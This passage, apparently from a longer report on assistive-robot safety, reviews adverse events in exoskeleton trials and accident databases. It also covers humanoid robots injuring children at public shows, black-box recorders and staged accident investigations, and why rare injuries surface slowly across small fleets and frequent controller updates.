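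Skin damage is the most common problem. Two studies of the ABLE exoskeleton, a device for people with spinal cord injury, recorded adverse events at different rates. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* reports 81 adverse events in 242 sessions, mostly skin damage and pain. Assessors attributed eight of them to the device. None was serious, and nobody fell or broke a bone. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* reports 17 events in 100 sessions with the exoskeleton and 31 in 100 sessions with unpowered leg braces. The first study recorded about twice as many events per session with ABLE as the second, which may be because the participants differed or because one team recorded minor complaints more thoroughly.

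Only 36 of the 87 studies in the larger review gave any information on adverse effects, and five of the 15 articles on walking speed did not report whether any had occurred. When a study does not mention adverse effects, there may have been none, or the researchers may not have recorded them.

Accident databases add cases from ordinary use, but they also have gaps. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* summarises a search by He and others (a different group from the developers of RIGID) of published studies and MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. They found malfunctions, skin and tissue damage, and two fractures. Such a database contains no uneventful sessions, so nobody can calculate a rate from it alone. Ten injury reports could come from a thousand sessions or a million. Near misses can also go unreported, because a carer who catches a stumbling patient prevents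 the injury that would have prompted a report.

The categories may also be a poor fit for learned controllers. The FDA's list of nine exoskeleton risks, which *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* reproduces, includes use error and malfunctions that lead to "unanticipated operation". A learned controller can cause an unanticipated movement even when nothing has malfunctioned. A clinic that inspects the device and finds no broken part might record the accident as a use error, or not report it.

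*Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a review of 38 studies, reports that most adverse events were mild and tended to occur when people first wore a device or after training became more intense. Users need closer monitoring at these times, and also in the weeks after a maker updates a controller's weights, because an update also changes what the user's body has to cope with.

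### Humanoids at public shows

Videos of accidents spread much faster than adverse-event reports, but they can be harder to interpret. In June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in western China, spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), from the magazine China Newsweek, reports that many children were watching from close by with no barrier. According to 星島頭條's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), from the Hong Kong news group Sing Tao, the robot was a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, and a parent later said the boy was fine.

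The cause of the kick remains unclear. The boy's parents said that staff were operating the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. Notizie.it's *Cina, robot colpisce un bambino con un calcio nello stomaco* reports that nobody has officially confirmed this. News reports also describe the video differently. In Sing Tao's account, the robot stopped at once and backed away, but in Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China*, it stumbled, recovered its balance and carried on.

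If an operator triggered the kick, the robot may have correctly carried out a command, so the incident is not evidence that a learned controller selected the movement. It does show that a robot moving fast enough to entertain a crowd can hurt a child who stands too close. A barrier would have prevented the injury at the show, but a humanoid that helps someone out of bed has to work within reach of that person. Its maker would need to block such fast movements whenever it is in a home.

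中国新闻周刊 describes two more accidents at shows in China. In November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a mistake with the controls. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path at a shopping centre in Chengdu and knocked down an older person, who suffered bruising. The Chengdu accident is closer to what care home staff would worry about, but without the robot's data nobody can tell whether a sensor, a controller or a person caused it.

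Other videos are fake. 新黄河's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, found that an Indonesian marketing team had staged a clip that circulated as a robot attack in China. Counting videos of apparent attacks would therefore be a poor way to estimate how often robots hurt people.

### Recorders and staged investigations

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box", a device similar to an aircraft's flight data recorder. Investigators could use a record of the operator's commands to determine whether someone had triggered a kick. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) offers a draft open standard for such a recorder.

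Investigators also need practice in combining a robot's recorded data with what people saw. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which volunteers played the parts and one of them wore the exoskeleton. Other volunteers, acting as investigators, interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, compared their accounts with the recorder's data, and tried to work out what happened, why, and what changes would prevent it from happening again.

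This was one of a series of mock accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield and others, 2020) had proposed one with an assisted-living robot, one with an educational or toy robot and one with a self-driving vehicle. The organisers of a staged accident know what happened, so they can see which facts the investigators miss and improve the recorder or the interviews before a real accident hurts someone. However, role-players cannot reproduce everything about a real accident. For example, a carer who fears losing her job may be less frank than a volunteer playing the part.

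For a learned controller, the recorder has to store enough for an engineer to run the network again and get the same action. For a feeding arm, this would include:

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every sensor reading, exactly as the network received it | The situation the controller responded to |
| The weights in use, and any memory of earlier readings | Which version of the controller was running, and in what state |
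| Random numbers, if the controller uses them | Whether another run would have produced a different action |
| The network's command, and the command after any run-time limit | Whether a limit altered the movement or failed to |
| Measured positions and forces | Whether the motors did what the command required |
| Input from the user, carers and remote operators, with times | Whether a person started, stopped or steered the movement |

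A small controller's records need little storage. At four bytes per number, a full record of the hip exoskeleton's readings and commands takes up about 14 megabytes an hour. The weights take up about 43 kilobytes, so the recorder could save a copy of them after every session.

Camera images need much more storage. Uncompressed colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, taken ten times a second, would fill about 33 gigabytes an hour. Compressing them would change the pixels slightly, so the network might give a different command when engineers replay the accident. It might be better to keep the exact images for the last few minutes and save them whenever the force is high or someone presses stop. The user would also need to agree to the recording, since the robot may be with her while she washes or undresses.

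With a complete log, engineers can replay the accident and change one reading at a time to see whether the controller's command changes. If a shift of two millimetres in the mouth's recorded position would have sent the arm the other way, they have found a sharp jump in the controller's response, and they can search for others at similar readings.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible for a robot that applies explicit rules, because the record could show which rule it applied and which fact it had wrong. The exoskeleton's network, however, has 192 hidden units, and its internal states are one number per unit for each set of readings. Recovering them all may not give an investigator a reason that a carer or a court would recognise.

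Investigators can't tell from an accident log why training produced the controller's response. They would need the maker's training data, the objective and perhaps the simulator to check, for example, whether any simulated person had a tremor. Even then they might find only a likely cause, which they would have to test by retraining the network with new data. They also can't replay the user's behaviour, because the user might have reacted differently if the robot had moved differently.

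Interviews can supply some of the missing information. In the earlier example of a carer who presses "resume" too soon, the log would record the button press and the spoon's movement, but only the carer could explain that the word "Ready" on the screen had misled her. Investigators who looked only at the log would probably blame her and leave the screen unchanged.

### What only long use can show

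Some hazards develop as people live with a robot, even if its behaviour stays the same. Brian Marquis can now answer a yes-or-no question about exercise. If his dementia gets worse, he may keep answering "yes" out of habit without understanding what he has agreed to. Carers may stop checking a medicine reminder after it has worked for six months.

Rare events also take a long time to appear. If a robot injures someone once in every $D$ days of use on average, and $N$ homes each have one, the expected wait for the first injury is

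$$T = \frac{D}{N}$$

If a robot causes one injury in 10,000 days of use, the first injury will occur after an average of 500 days with robots in 20 homes, or ten days with robots in 1,000 homes. The larger fleet reveals the problem sooner but exposes 1,000 people to it.

Updates make the problem worse for a learned controller. If the maker sends out new weights every three months, 20 homes provide about 1,800 days of use for each version. At the same injury rate, about five out of six versions would be replaced without having injured anyone, and the maker could easily mistake this for evidence that they were safe.

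A maker can learn faster from events that are more common than injuries, such as emergency stops, calls for a carer, or commands that a run-time limit altered. If these suddenly double after an update, the maker has a reason to withdraw the update before anyone gets hurt. A decrease is harder to interpret. The controller may have improved, the user may have learned to avoid movements that cause trouble, or a carer may have tired of the alarms and switched them off. To find out, the maker would have to ask the user and carer, in addition to keeping any records the law requires.

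The first homes also tend to be unusual. Brenda Marquis found her robot by writing to a robotics professor at the nearby university, so the household had an interested carer and expert help nearby, and a later buyer may have neither. Early deployments can therefore understate the risks for people who live alone, who have the most to gain from a working robot but are the least likely to be rescued if it fails.
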